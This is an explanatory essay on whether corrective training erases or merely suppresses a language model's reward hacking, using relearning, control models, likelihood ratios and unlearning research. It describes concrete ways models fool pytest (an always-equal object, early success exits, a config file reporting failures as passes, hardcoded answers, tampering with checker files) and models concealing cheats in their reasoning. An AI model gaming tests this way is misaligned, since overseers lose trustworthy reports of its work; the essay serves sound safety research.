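# When a suppressed behavior returns with details nobody retaught: what this shows about whether it persisted

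## What does it mean for a behavior to return with untaught details?

Developers sometimes find that a language model has learned something they did not want, such as a way to cheat on its tests, and they train it further until the behavior stops. The model then behaves the same whether the training erased the behavior or only suppressed it. One way to find out which happened is to train the model again on data that leaves out the details of the old behavior, then look for those details in its output.

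In an invented example, a company trains a model to write programs and rewards it whenever a program passes automatic tests, which compare the value the program returns with the correct value. The model learns to write programs that return a special object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison succeeds. Each time, it also adds the same pointless comment to the code, "tides permitting". The company notices and trains the model on honest solutions until both the trick and the comment disappear. Months later, somebody trains the model on a few dozen examples of a simpler cheat, programs that recognize the test inputs and return the expected answers from a list. None of these examples contains the special object or mentions tides. Does the model now just list answers, as the examples taught it to, or does the old trick come back with its comment?

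Both cheats are realistic. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) describes the always-equal object as one of three known ways to fool pytest, a common Python testing tool. The other two are to end the test run with a success signal before pytest records a failure, and to add a configuration file that makes pytest report failures as passes. When Hu and colleagues trained four models in an environment that allowed all three, two favored the early exit, one favored the configuration file, and one took up the early exit later and less often. None made the always-equal object its main method, so it is a reasonable choice for an unusual exploit. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) lists the plainer cheat, hardcoding, among the loopholes of a training environment built to induce cheating.

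Odd verbal habits also arise in practice. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the growing use of goblin metaphors by the company's models to one reward signal, which was meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality but happened to score creature metaphors highly. The habit then spread to answers given without that personality. This shows that training can give a model a verbal habit unrelated to the task, though it isn't a case of a corrected behavior returning.

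### The basic terms

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing the intended task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) defines it using a proxy reward, which equals 1 when the tests pass, and a true reward, which equals 1 when the answer is correct. A model is hacking when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. In the invented case, a program that returns the always-equal object meets both conditions.

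Corrective training is further training meant to stop a behavior the model has already learned. Here, it was the round of honest solutions. Researchers call it unlearning when the aim is to make a model forget specific facts, texts or abilities, and much of the relevant evidence comes from research on unlearning. Corrective training can lead to suppression, where the behavior no longer appears but the weights still hold what produced it, or to removal, where the weights no longer hold what produced it.

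Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact definition. They consider a question whose answer could easily have been different, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after the original training, and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has fully removed the answer if and only if

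I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Put less formally, somebody who studied the corrected weights by any method at all would do no better than chance at telling which answer the model had learned.

The same definition applies to the comment. Imagine that a coin toss before the first training decided whether the model would learn to write "tides permitting" or "mind the geese". The corrected weights contain no information about the result if the corrective training removed the behavior, and some information, up to the full one bit in a fair coin toss, if it only suppressed the behavior. Removal can therefore be partial, and a test that finds some information does not show that the whole behavior survived intact. Deeb and Roger estimate the amount indirectly, from what comes back when they retrain the model.

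Relearning means training a corrected model again on data that may bring the behavior back, called the relearning data. Relearning alone shows little about whether the behavior persisted, because the new data might have produced the old trick in any model. So the experiment needs a control model that never learned the details and is trained on the same relearning data. In the invented case, this could be a sister model that practiced on the same programming problems, but with tests that the always-equal object could not bypass. *Shallow Beliefs* uses a control of this sort, trained in a copy of the environment with the loopholes patched.

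Suppose that after relearning, 30 of every 100 cheating programs from the corrected model use the always-equal object, compared with 4 of every 100 from its sister model. The difference of 26 is the excess recovery, which the relearning data and general programming knowledge do not explain. Without the sister model, an observer would have attributed all 30 to the old training.

In unlearning research, the ideal control is a model retrained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) base their account of the problem on this control in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They expect harmless fine-tuning not to bring the forgotten content out of a retrained model, but it often does bring it out of an unlearned one. Deeb and Roger point out that retraining a large model on filtered data is impractical, so most developers would have to settle for something like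 the sister model.

### Which details count as untaught

An untaught detail is one that was part of the original behavior, is absent from the relearning data, and could not be inferred from that data. The comment "tides permitting" is an example. It appeared in the old cheating programs, it does not appear in the hardcoding examples, and nobody could infer it from a list of expected answers.

Other details look similar and fail:

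- After relearning, the model starts to end test runs early, a trick it never used before. However striking this is, it is a new cheat. The detail was no part of the original behavior, so it cannot have returned.
- The old cheating answers all closed with the sentence "All tests should now pass", and the model writes that sentence again. But the hardcoding examples happen to close with it too. The model may simply have copied it from the relearning data.
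- The old model never mentioned its trick in the working that it wrote out before the code, and the relearned model is silent about its cheating as well. The hardcoding examples contain only code, so they did not show this silence. Still, one could have predicted it. Hu and colleagues gave their models no reward for concealment, and in two of the four nearly all the cheats came with working that hid or disguised them (in the other two, about 30%).

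The always-equal object is harder to interpret than the comment. It was part of the original behavior and is absent from the hardcoding examples, but a model might still infer it from them. A model that learns that passing the tests matters more than solving the problem might look for other ways to pass, and models trained on large amounts of code have probably seen this one. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on low-stakes hacks led models to use hacks that the training had not shown. The exploit may therefore be partly an inference, so its return is informative only in comparison with the control model. The comment is much stronger evidence, because a control model would be very unlikely to produce the same two words by chance.

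Deeb and Roger apply the same standard to facts. It should be practically impossible to guess any one fact from the others and the rest of the training data. They add a check that does not rely on anyone's judgment of what can be guessed. If a model never learned any of the facts, training it on some of them should not raise its accuracy on the others. For the comment, the sister model provides this check.

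### What the relearning data can contain

Experiments differ in how much of the old behavior they show the model again, so the same returning detail means different things in different experiments.

A partial signal contains some of what the corrective training suppressed and leaves out the rest. In the invented case, the relearning data would be programs that use the always-equal object, with the comment deleted from every one. This data teaches the exploit directly, so only the comment can serve as an untaught detail. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) includes an experiment of this type with text, in which the researchers retrain a model on a limited subset of the passages it was supposed to forget and look for keywords. Deeb and Roger similarly retrain on one group of facts and test on another.

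A generic signal shows the same kind of behavior, such as cheating, but no part of the specific cheat that was suppressed. The hardcoding examples are a signal of this sort. The closest case in unlearning research is a model that has supposedly forgotten the Harry Potter books and is then trained on general writing about wizards and magic. That example comes from *BLUR* (2025), which Yoon and colleagues describe as a set of tests that grades relearning data by how relevant it is to the forgotten content.

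Relearning data may also be unrelated to the behavior. The least related data in *BLUR* is "lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that printers use as filler. For the coding model, chemistry questions with honest answers would be unrelated data. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used 6,000 worked examples of reasoning in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. Unrelated data is also a generic signal, and a detail that returns after training on it is very hard to attribute to inference, because nothing in the data suggests even that cheating is wanted.

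At the opposite extreme, He and colleagues also retrained corrected model organisms on the kind of data that had created their faults. Model organisms are models deliberately trained to show a known fault so that researchers can study it. This retraining is a fair test of how well a correction holds up, but it cannot reveal an untaught detail because the data supplies everything that might return.

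Related and unrelated data are harder to separate than these examples suggest. In *BLUR*, data that overlapped more with the forgotten content brought back more of it. Yoon and colleagues attribute part of this pattern to unequal amounts of training and argue that similar sentence structure matters more than a similar topic. If they are right, hardcoding examples laid out exactly like the old cheating programs may be a stronger signal than their content would suggest, and an experimenter should vary the layout as well as the subject.

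### How fast it returns, and which version

Relearning allows two measurements. The first is speed, which is how many examples or training steps the corrected model needs before it cheats at some chosen rate. The second is which version of the behavior returns, measured by counting how many of the programs that cheat after relearning use the always-equal object, how many only list the answers, and how many include the comment.

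How quickly a behavior returns is a separate question from whether it returns with untaught details. One corrected model might begin to cheat after ten examples but only ever hardcode. Another might need a thousand examples and then produce the always-equal object, including the detail about tides. The first model returned to cheating faster, but only the second reproduced something that its new data did not supply. Speed is also hard to interpret on its own because, as Deeb and Roger note, there is no reliable baseline for how many steps a model should need to relearn information that was truly gone.

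A search of the code will find the comment, but finding the always-equal object is not enough to confirm the exploit, because the program might be correct anyway and the object might do nothing. Hu and colleagues count a program as a confirmed hack only if a detector finds one of the three tricks in the code, the program passes the ordinary tests, and it fails a stricter check on which the tricks do not work. The same rule would work for the invented case.

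Cheats can be distinctive enough to make such a count informative. Khalifa and colleagues gave models an arithmetic puzzle together with the file that checks the answer. One model, fine-tuned on data with a small share of cheating examples and then trained by reward, cheated on 96.3% of problems, always by tampering with the checking file. Another, trained by reward alone, cheated on 60.7%, always by changing the target number to one it could reach. Two models can therefore both be reward hackers but use almost entirely different methods. These models also differed in size, so the contrast does not prove that the fine-tuning data determined the form of the cheat.

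### Why a developer wants to know

Models usually receive more training after a correction. He and colleagues describe models passing through several stages of training before release, and people continue to fine-tune them afterwards, especially when the weights are public. Any later stage, even one with an unrelated purpose, may bring back a behavior that an earlier stage only suppressed. In one of the two models that He and colleagues corrected by ordinary fine-tuning, the rate of a suppressed cheat rose from 5.9% to 11.1% after training on the reasoning examples.

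Reward hacking still occurs in recent models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same testing software (METR, 2026).

If the always-equal trick is gone from the coding model's weights, the company can train the model further on, say, database code with no special risk of reviving the trick, although the model could still learn to cheat from scratch. If the trick is only suppressed, the company has to check for it after every round of training, including rounds that have nothing to do with tests. It also has to warn customers who fine-tune the model themselves, since a customer who has never heard of the exploit would have no reason to look for it.

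## Why would a returning detail say more than fast relearning?

Speed is the older of the two measurements, and psychologists used it on people long before anyone trained a neural network. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he memorized lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and memorized them again. He took the time he saved on the second occasion as his measure of what he had retained, and psychologists call it savings. Murre and Dros (2015), who repeated the work in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, give a simple case. Somebody who needs 25 repetitions to learn a list, and 20 to relearn it a day later, has saved 5 of the 25, or 20%. If L is the time that the first learning took and R the time that relearning took, then

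savings = (L − R) / L.

Ebbinghaus relearned lists after 24 hours in about 34% less time than he first took to learn them. This measure, called savings, is useful because it can detect a memory too weak for recall. A person who cannot recite any of an old list may still relearn it faster than a new one.

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) applied the same reasoning to image classifiers in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*. They tried several ways of making a network forget some of its training images, then counted how many passes through those images it needed to relearn them. After some simple methods, such as training on random labels, the network failed on the images as intended but relearned them very quickly, so they concluded that the information was probably still in the weights. Networks treated with their own method, which adds noise to the weights, took longer to relearn the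 images, closer to the time needed by a network that had never seen them.

Relearning speed is still a common test. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) includes a test that trains the model on the forgotten data for five passes. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that models relearn quickly after standard unlearning, but that a fresh network trained to imitate an unlearned model relearns much more slowly.

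### Why speed is ambiguous

An early problem with savings was that people get better at memorizing syllables with practice, so part of the time saved on a second attempt may come from general skill rather than from having learned that particular list. According to Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, this was one reason researchers largely abandoned the measure. Ebbinghaus practiced at length before his experiment to reduce the effect, and Dros, the only subject of the replication, learned 33 practice lists.

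A capable model can learn a behavior quickly even if it retained none of it. Tran and Woo (2026) note in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* that models already trained on related data learn a new task faster than untrained ones, even when both start at similar accuracy. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) construct an extreme case in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Their tiny model's output carries no information about the correct label, yet the model answers perfectly after a single training step, because the input is identical to the label and the model only has to learn to pass it on. Hardcoding is similar, since a model that can see the tests only has to copy the expected answers.

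Corrective training can also change how fast a model learns, in either direction. Murre and Chessa prove that savings measure retention exactly if memory strength grows steadily with study time, at the same rate on both occasions. Suppose instead that a model learns at rate v originally and at rate w after correction, and that a fraction f of the old strength survives. The same algebra then gives

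savings = 1 − (1 − f) × v/w.

If none of the behavior's old strength survives but the model now learns twice as fast, savings are 50%. If half of the old strength survives but the model learns half as fast, savings are zero.

Experiments with networks show distortions of this kind. Rosati and colleagues tried to remove what a small BERT language model had learned about a task. The model then needed more than three times as many steps to relearn the task as a control model that had never learned it. The control model also did worse on other tasks, so it was not a perfect match. They then rescaled some of the first model's weights without changing any of its outputs, and in the one run they compared, relearning took about 90% fewer steps. Both versions held the same information, so a difference in retention cannot explain the difference in speed.

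*UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with retrained models after giving each a brief round of relearning on the forgotten class. Every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten class than the retrained model did on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity faces. The result for digits amounts to negative savings, which makes no sense as an amount of memory. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) suggests one way relearning could slow down. Some methods push a model's internal representations farther from where they were, and a larger shift may take more training to undo.

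Tran and Woo designed their method to make relearning slow. They derive an upper limit on the delay by multiplying how badly the model does on the forgotten data by how awkward the optimization problem is. The second quantity can rise without any information leaving the weights. Their method gave long delays in image classifiers relearning by plain gradient descent, but when they added its components to existing methods for an image generator and retrained with Adam, a different optimizer, relearning became faster. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), relearning left the models almost unchanged when the size of the training steps was cut to a tenth. Deeb and Roger conclude that relearning time is a poor test of any method that deliberately makes fine-tuning harder.

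Relearning can also be slow when everything persists. In another construction by Rosati and colleagues, a model stores a label, +1 or −1, as a single number and then trains on many examples whose label is 0. Each example shrinks the number without changing its sign. The sign still fully reveals the old label, so nothing is lost by the mutual-information definition. But the model starts relearning from almost the same place as a model that never learned the label, so it takes almost as long.

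### The argument as a ratio

An observation supports persistence to the extent that it is more common when the behavior persisted than when it did not. The likelihood ratio expresses this:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the behavior persisted) / P(observation, if it did not).

The odds of persistence after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Odds of r to 1 correspond to a probability of r / (1 + r).

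Suppose a company has corrected many coding models and somehow knows in which of them the old cheat persisted. It retrains them all on hardcoding examples and records whether each model returns to cheating within, say, 50 examples, and whether its cheating programs show an arbitrary detail of the old ones. The detail might be that the old programs always called their main variable "parcel". This is much less distinctive than "tides permitting", and one model in eight would use that name anyway. All the numbers in the table are invented.

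| Observation after relearning | If the behavior persisted | If it did not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of persistence, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast return to cheating | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 64% |
| One arbitrary detail | 60% | 12.5% | 4.8 | 83% |
| Three independent details | 21.6% | 0.2% | 111 | 99% |
| Three details that always travel together | 60% | 12.5% | 4.8 | 83% |

Fast return occurs here in 90% of the models where the behavior persisted, while the detail returns in only 60%. Fast return is still weaker evidence of persistence, because it also occurs in half of the models where nothing persisted. The detail is stronger evidence only because it appears less often than fast return in those models.

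On these numbers, though, a missing detail is weaker evidence of removal than slow relearning is, at least if nobody has made the model relearn slowly on purpose. If the variable name fails to return, the likelihood ratio for persistence is 40% / 87.5%, or about 0.46, which lowers the probability of persistence from 50% to 31%. For slow relearning, the ratio is 10% / 50%, or 0.2, which lowers the probability from 50% to 17%.

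In practice, the tester can estimate the 12.5% from a set of control models. The 60% is harder to estimate, because that requires models in which the behavior is already known to have persisted. But the argument doesn't need a precise estimate. If the true figure were 30%, the ratio for one detail would still be 2.4, which is higher than the ratio for speed.

### Three details or one

The third row of the table holds only if the details are independent. Each detail returns in 60% of the models where the behavior persisted, so all three return in 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%, of those models. All three return in one in 512 of the other models. The ratio of the two rates is 4.8³, or about 111.

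But suppose the old programs shared a variable name, an unusual indentation and a closing comment because the model had picked up all three from one widely copied code template. A control model will then show all three whenever it uses the template, which happens one time in eight, not one time in 512. The three details therefore count as one, and the probability goes back to 83%.

Dependence between the details weakens the evidence mainly when they tend to appear together in models where nothing persisted. If they are independent in those models but always return as a group where the behavior persisted, because relearning revives the whole of the old cheat, the ratio is 60% divided by one in 512, or about 307. Dependence of this kind makes the evidence stronger. A tester can check for the harmful kind by counting how often control models show the details together.

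### When the advantage disappears

If the detail is something that models tend to write anyway, the control models will show it too. If a closing line such as "All tests should now pass" appeared in 55% of the control models and 60% of the models where the cheat persisted, the ratio would be only 1.1. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Secret Sharer* that any decent model of English will assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. High probability alone therefore does not show that a model learned a phrase from particular data.

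A model may also infer a detail from other data. Golatkar and colleagues point out that nobody needs to see a forgotten set of face photographs to know that most of the faces have two eyes. The inference can be much less obvious. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a retrained model tested on TOFU, an unlearning benchmark, often gave correct answers about material it was never trained on, including answers that looked hard to guess.

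Choosing the detail after seeing the result weakens the evidence most, and it is easy to do by accident. Suppose an observer compares 20 features of the old programs, such as variable names, spacing, the order of the functions and the wording of comments. If each has an independent 12.5% chance of appearing in a model where nothing persisted, the chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.875²⁰, or 93%. Where the behavior persisted, at least one is almost certain to appear. The ratio for "some old feature came back" is therefore about 1.07, lower than the ratio for speed. The observer can avoid this problem by listing the details before relearning, or by searching the control models' output just as freely and counting what turns up there.

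### Counting surprise in bits

Carlini and colleagues offer a more exact way to measure how surprising a detail is. They wanted to know whether models memorize secrets in their training data, such as credit card numbers. So they drew a random string, planted it in the data, trained the model, and compared the probability it assigned to the planted string with the probabilities of all the other strings they could have drawn. If there are N candidates and the planted string comes r-th in order of probability, its exposure is

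exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r.

In one experiment, researchers planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in a collection of financial news. The planted number ranked as the most probable of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, which gave it the maximum exposure of about 30 bits. The second most probable number differed from it by one digit and was about 15 times less probable.

The measure is linked to the likelihood ratio. A string that was never planted is equally likely to land anywhere in the order, so it reaches k bits or more with a probability of about 2 to the power −k. Three bits correspond to one chance in eight, the figure for the variable name, and ten bits to about one in a thousand. Adding the bits of independent details is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities.

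Exposure can also reveal traces that never appear in the output. When Carlini and colleagues tested the model behind Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, a phrase planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of about 10. The model assigned it roughly a thousand times the probability of a random alternative but was still unlikely to write it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) also uses exposure to detect slight memorization of codes planted in fine-tuning data when the generated text shows none.

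To test a corrected model organism, the tester would choose the comment at random before the original training. If the comment has two words, each drawn from a list of a thousand, there are a million possible comments and the maximum exposure is about 20 bits. After relearning, the tester would compute the comment's exposure in both the corrected model and the control model. A control model that was never trained on the comment should give about 1 bit, the median for strings nobody planted.

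A comment that arose by itself, like "tides permitting", is harder to score because nobody drew it from a list. *Unmasking the Secret Code* notes that exposure depends on the set of candidates, and here the tester has to invent that set. The comment might look far more surprising when ranked among all pairs of English words than among short phrases that programmers use to hedge.

Bits of surprise also describe only the denominator of the likelihood ratio, the chance that the detail would appear if the behavior had not persisted. Suppose a 30-bit string returns in only 1% of the models where the behavior persisted. A model that had lost the behavior would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing the string, so the ratio would be about ten million. But if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the string slipped into the relearning data by mistake, that chance replaces the one in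 a billion, and the ratio falls to roughly 10. Beyond a certain length, the tester gains more by searching the relearning data for the string than by making it longer.

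## Why does relearning one part of what a network knew bring back the rest?

The test depends on suppressed details coming back when the relearning data leaves them out. Researchers first saw this in small neural networks in the 1980s. A network stores many things in the same weights, so when retraining on some of those things repairs the weights, the others can come back too.

### Early experiments with networks and people

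Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski reported this effect in 1986. *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading*, an informal replication by cybertronai, describes their design. They trained a network to match 20 written words with patterns that stood for their meanings, damaged its connections, and then retrained it on only 18 of the words. Its performance on the other two improved as well.

A year later, Hinton and Plaut ran a larger version of the experiment in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987). They trained a network with 100 hidden units on 100 pairs of random ten-digit binary strings until it could produce the second string of each pair from the first. Because the strings were random, no pair gave any clue to another. They then trained the network on five new pairs, which interfered with the old ones. Finally, they retrained it on 50 of the original pairs and tracked its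 errors on the other 50. In the early passes, the untouched pairs improved almost as much as the retrained ones. The same happened when they retrained 10 pairs and left 90 untouched.

Their explanation was that the five new pairs had pushed many weights away from their old values, and that retraining on any of the old pairs pushed all of those weights back. They compared this to sharpening photographs from a camera that has gone out of focus. Someone with a sharp picture and a blurred picture of the same scene can use the two to work out a correction that will also sharpen every other blurred picture from that camera.

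Hinton and Plaut also calculated the size of the effect, for a simpler network with no hidden units and random noise in its weights. If each input digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a small training step on one pair improves another pair, on average, by a quarter as much as a step on that other pair would. After one step on 50 pairs, an untouched pair has received 50 of these quarter benefits. A retrained pair has received 49 of them plus the full benefit of its own training. The untouched pair therefore improves by

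(50 × 0.25) / (1 + 49 × 0.25) = 0.94

times as much as the retrained one. With 10 retrained pairs, the same formula gives 0.77. These figures hold only at the start of retraining, and the transfer shrinks as retraining goes on.

In *Unicycling Helps Your French* (1995), Harvey and Stone trained a network of the same design on 100 pairs, disturbed its weights, and then trained it only on five pairs it had never seen. When the disturbance was random noise, performance on the original 100 pairs improved after the first pass in 248 of 380 runs, and was still better in most runs after 50 passes. When the disturbance came from learning another five pairs, performance improved at first in 241 runs, but the share of runs showing improvement fell below half after the fifth pass. All 380 runs started from a single trained network, and the counts do not show how large the gains were.

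They explained the result with geometry. The weights can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the original solution as the center of a sphere. Forgetting moves the point to a random place on the sphere's surface, and training on an unrelated task then moves it towards a distant target outside the sphere. In a space with very many dimensions, a straight line from that place to the target nearly always passes through the sphere first, so the weights come closer to the original solution before they move away. The effect in the experiments was weaker than this argument predicts, probably because training does not move weights in straight lines.

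Hinton suggested that the gain might arise because training on new pairs makes a network's outputs less extreme. This can lower its error on the old pairs even if it recovers none of them. Suppose a network has forgotten a binary digit and gives a confident answer that is wrong half the time. Its average squared error is 0.5. If it always answered 0.5 instead, its error would be only 0.25, although it would still know nothing about the digit.

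*Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) raises the general form of this objection. Earlier explanations had not properly separated recovery, which depends on the original learning, from generalization, which would also help a network that had never learned the items. The study tracked weight changes in networks with hidden units and found recovery even without generalization. Recovery was greater when the weights moved further back towards their old values.

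The replication of the 1986 experiment shows how easy it is to confuse surviving knowledge with new learning. After half of the weights were removed, retraining the network on 18 words raised its accuracy on the features of the two other words' meanings from 80.5% to 82.5%, averaged over 30 runs. Individual runs ranged from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 15, and retraining for four times as long produced an average loss of 5 points instead. Accuracy recovered only when the meanings of different words shared features. But retraining on the 18 words could teach those shared features to a network that had never seen the other two, and the replication did not include such a network as a control.

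People sometimes show the effect too. In 2001 Stone, Hunkin and Hornby had participants learn the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard, wait until they had forgotten some of them, and then relearn a portion. The participants also got better at the positions they had not relearned. *Free-Lunch Learning* (Stone and Jupp, 2007) reports that a control group, which learned something new instead of relearning, recovered less. Other studies have found no recovery. Seeing part of a memorized list can even make the rest harder to recall, an effect psychologists call part-set cueing inhibition.

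### Free-lunch learning

Stone and Jupp gave the effect its name, free-lunch learning, and proved that it occurs in linear networks. The output of such a network is a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x, where x is the list of inputs and w the list of weights. Their protocol has three steps:

1. The network learns two sets of associations, A₁ and A₂.
2. It partly forgets both sets, and the experimenter measures its squared error on A₁, called E_pre.
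3. It relearns only A₂, and the experimenter measures the error on A₁ again, called E_post.

The amount of free-lunch learning is

δ = E_pre − E_post,

which is positive if relearning A₂ improved performance on A₁.

The proof makes three main assumptions. The first is that the network has at least as many weights as associations, so it can learn both sets perfectly. The second is that forgetting adds random noise to the weights, and the noise is equally likely to point in any direction, whatever the network has learned. The third is that relearning moves the weights to the nearest point at which the network gets all of A₂ right. Under these assumptions, δ is positive more than half the time.

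To see why, let w₁ be the weights after forgetting and w₂ the weights after relearning. The weights that get A₂ right form a flat surface (a line, if the network has only two weights), and w₂ is the point on it nearest to w₁. Now reflect w₁ in this surface, as in a mirror, and call the reflection w₁*. The original weights lie on the surface, so forgetting was equally likely to lead to w₁ or to w₁*, and relearning would take both of them to w₂. A standard rule about parallelograms then gives

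δ(w₁) + δ(w₁*) = 2‖X₁(w₁ − w₂)‖²,

where X₁ contains the inputs of A₁. The right-hand side is a squared length, so it cannot be negative. Whenever relearning makes A₁ worse from one starting point, it improves A₁ by at least as much from the mirror image.

In a network with two weights and one association in each set, relearning one association helps the other 68% of the time. This probability approaches 100% as the network grows, provided both sets grow in proportion to it. *Free-lunch learning and directional distributions in artificial neural networks* (Jupp and Stone, 2008) later showed that the chance that relearning one set harms the other is at most 4/n₂, where n₂ is the number of associations relearned, or at most 8% for 50 associations.

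If the inputs are also random, relearning n₂ associations in a network with n weights removes, on average, a fraction n₂/n of the squared error on the others. The error falls by half with 100 weights and 50 relearned associations, but by only 9% with 1,000 weights and 90 relearned associations. A language model has billions of weights, so a few dozen examples would bring back almost nothing if corrective training worked like random noise. But corrective training pushes the weights in directions that depend on its examples, and a small amount of relearning data can undo a lot of this only if it acts on the same directions.

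### Forgetting by decay

Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, kept the same learning and relearning steps but induced forgetting by shrinking every weight towards zero by the same factor instead of adding noise. Relearning A₂ now made performance on A₁ worse on average. In simulations with 100 weights and 50 associations in each set, this drop in performance grew with the square of the amount of decay, as their theory predicted.

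To see why, suppose the correct output for an item in A₁ is either +1 or −1, and decay has halved it to 0.5 or −0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 in both cases. Relearning A₂ shifts the output for this item by an amount that depends only on A₂, say +0.2. If the correct output is +1, the output moves to 0.7 and the error falls to 0.09. If it is −1, the output moves to −0.3 and the error rises to 0.49. Averaged over the two cases, the error rises from 0.25 to 0.29.

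Under random noise, the same disturbance of the weights causes the errors on both A₁ and A₂, so correcting the errors on A₂ also removes part of the error on A₁. Under decay, the error on each item is proportional to that item's own answer. If the answers are unrelated, the errors on A₁ can't be predicted from the errors on A₂.

The two kinds of forgetting have nearly opposite results in large networks. Jupp and Stone showed that, with 500 associations in each set, relearning has at most a 0.8% chance of causing a loss under noise and at most about a 2.4% chance of causing a gain under decay (the second limit assumes that inputs and answers follow a normal distribution). Yet decay has not removed the associations, since dividing all the weights by r would restore every answer exactly. Whether relearning brings back an untouched item therefore depends on how the network lost it, as well as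 on whether the weights still hold it.

### A worked example

Corrective training is not much like random noise or uniform decay. The following illustration, which uses invented numbers, treats it as a push in one direction that affects everything the network is supposed to stop doing.

A linear network stores a number of items. The input for item i is

u_i + k·s,

where u_i belongs to that item alone, s is common to all the items, and k sets the size of the common part. All the u_i and s are unit vectors at right angles to one another. Each item has a stored answer y_i, either +1 or −1. The network stores the answers by having the weights y₁u₁ + y₂u₂ + …, so its output for item i is exactly y_i.

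In the coding model, s stands for whatever the weights use in all cheating programs, and each u_i stands for a particular detail of the old cheat. For example, one u_i might determine whether the pointless comment says "tides permitting" or "mind the geese".

Suppression subtracts a·s from the weights, which lowers every output by ak but doesn't change the part of the weights that stores the answers, along the u_i. With k = 1 and a = 3, the items whose answer is +1 now give −2, and those whose answer is −1 give −4. Every output is now negative, so the answers seem to be gone if you look only at the sign.

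Now retrain the network on m of the items until their outputs are correct again, using the smallest possible change to the weights. The m items all have the same deficit, so this change must be some number c times the sum of their inputs. It raises the output of each relearned item by c(1 + mk²), which has to equal ak, so c = ak/(1 + mk²). It raises the output of an untouched item by c·mk². The deficit that remains on the untouched item is therefore

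ak − ak·mk²/(1 + mk²) = ak/(1 + mk²).

With k = 1 and a = 3, the outputs for items outside the relearning data are as follows.

| Items relearned | Remaining deficit | Output if the stored answer is +1 | Output if the stored answer is −1 | Output if the network never stored the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −2 | −4 | −3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −1.75 | −0.75 |
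| 9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −1.3 | −0.3 |

After the network relearns nine items, the sign of its output on an untouched item again matches the correct answer. The output is 0.7 if the answer is +1 and −1.3 if it is −1. The nine relearned items contain no information about which answer is correct. Relearning them removed most of the common push, and the answer came from the untouched item's own part of the weights. A network that never stored the item would output −0.3 whatever the correct answer, and so would a network whose corrective training had also erased the item's own part.

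The last column also shows why E_pre − E_post means little without a control model. If the true answer is +1 and the network never stored it, the output still moves from −3 to −0.3, and the squared error falls from 16 to 1.69. The sign of the output distinguishes the two networks, because it changes with the true answer only in the network that stored it.

Relearning can bring back the old answers even when the training data contains none of the old items. Suppose the network trains instead on ten new items with the same common part, five with the answer +1 and five with −1. By the same algebra, the old items, which were not retrained, end at 0.73 and −1.27. Similarly, training the coding model on examples of a different cheat could bring back the old comment if both cheats depend on the same part of the weights.

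How much comes back depends heavily on the size of the common part. If k is 0.1 and a is 30, suppression lowers every output by 3, as before. But relearning nine items now leaves a deficit of 2.75, and the output for an untouched item with the answer +1 rises above zero only after more than 200 items are relearned. Hinton and Plaut warned of something similar in real networks. They noted that with enough training, networks tend to use different units for unrelated items, which leaves less in common for relearning to act on.

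Decay has a different result in the same network. If all the weights halve, the outputs become 0.5 and −0.5. Relearning ten items, five with each answer, raises five outputs and lowers the other five. The effects on the part all the items share cancel, so the output for an item that wasn't relearned doesn't change.

### How later training repairs an edit

Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, found a similar mechanism in knowledge-graph embeddings, which are models that store facts in three parts, such as "Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw". Each entity, such as Marie Curie or Warsaw, has its own row of numbers, and so does each relation, such as "born in". The model scores a fact by combining its three rows.

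An unlearning method makes such a model forget where Curie was born by changing the rows for Curie and Warsaw. But the model uses the same two rows for every other fact about Curie and Warsaw, so it gets worse at some of those facts. Users later continue to train the model on true facts, old and new. This training repairs the damage by moving the rows back towards their old values, which also restores the forgotten fact, even though the training data never contains it.

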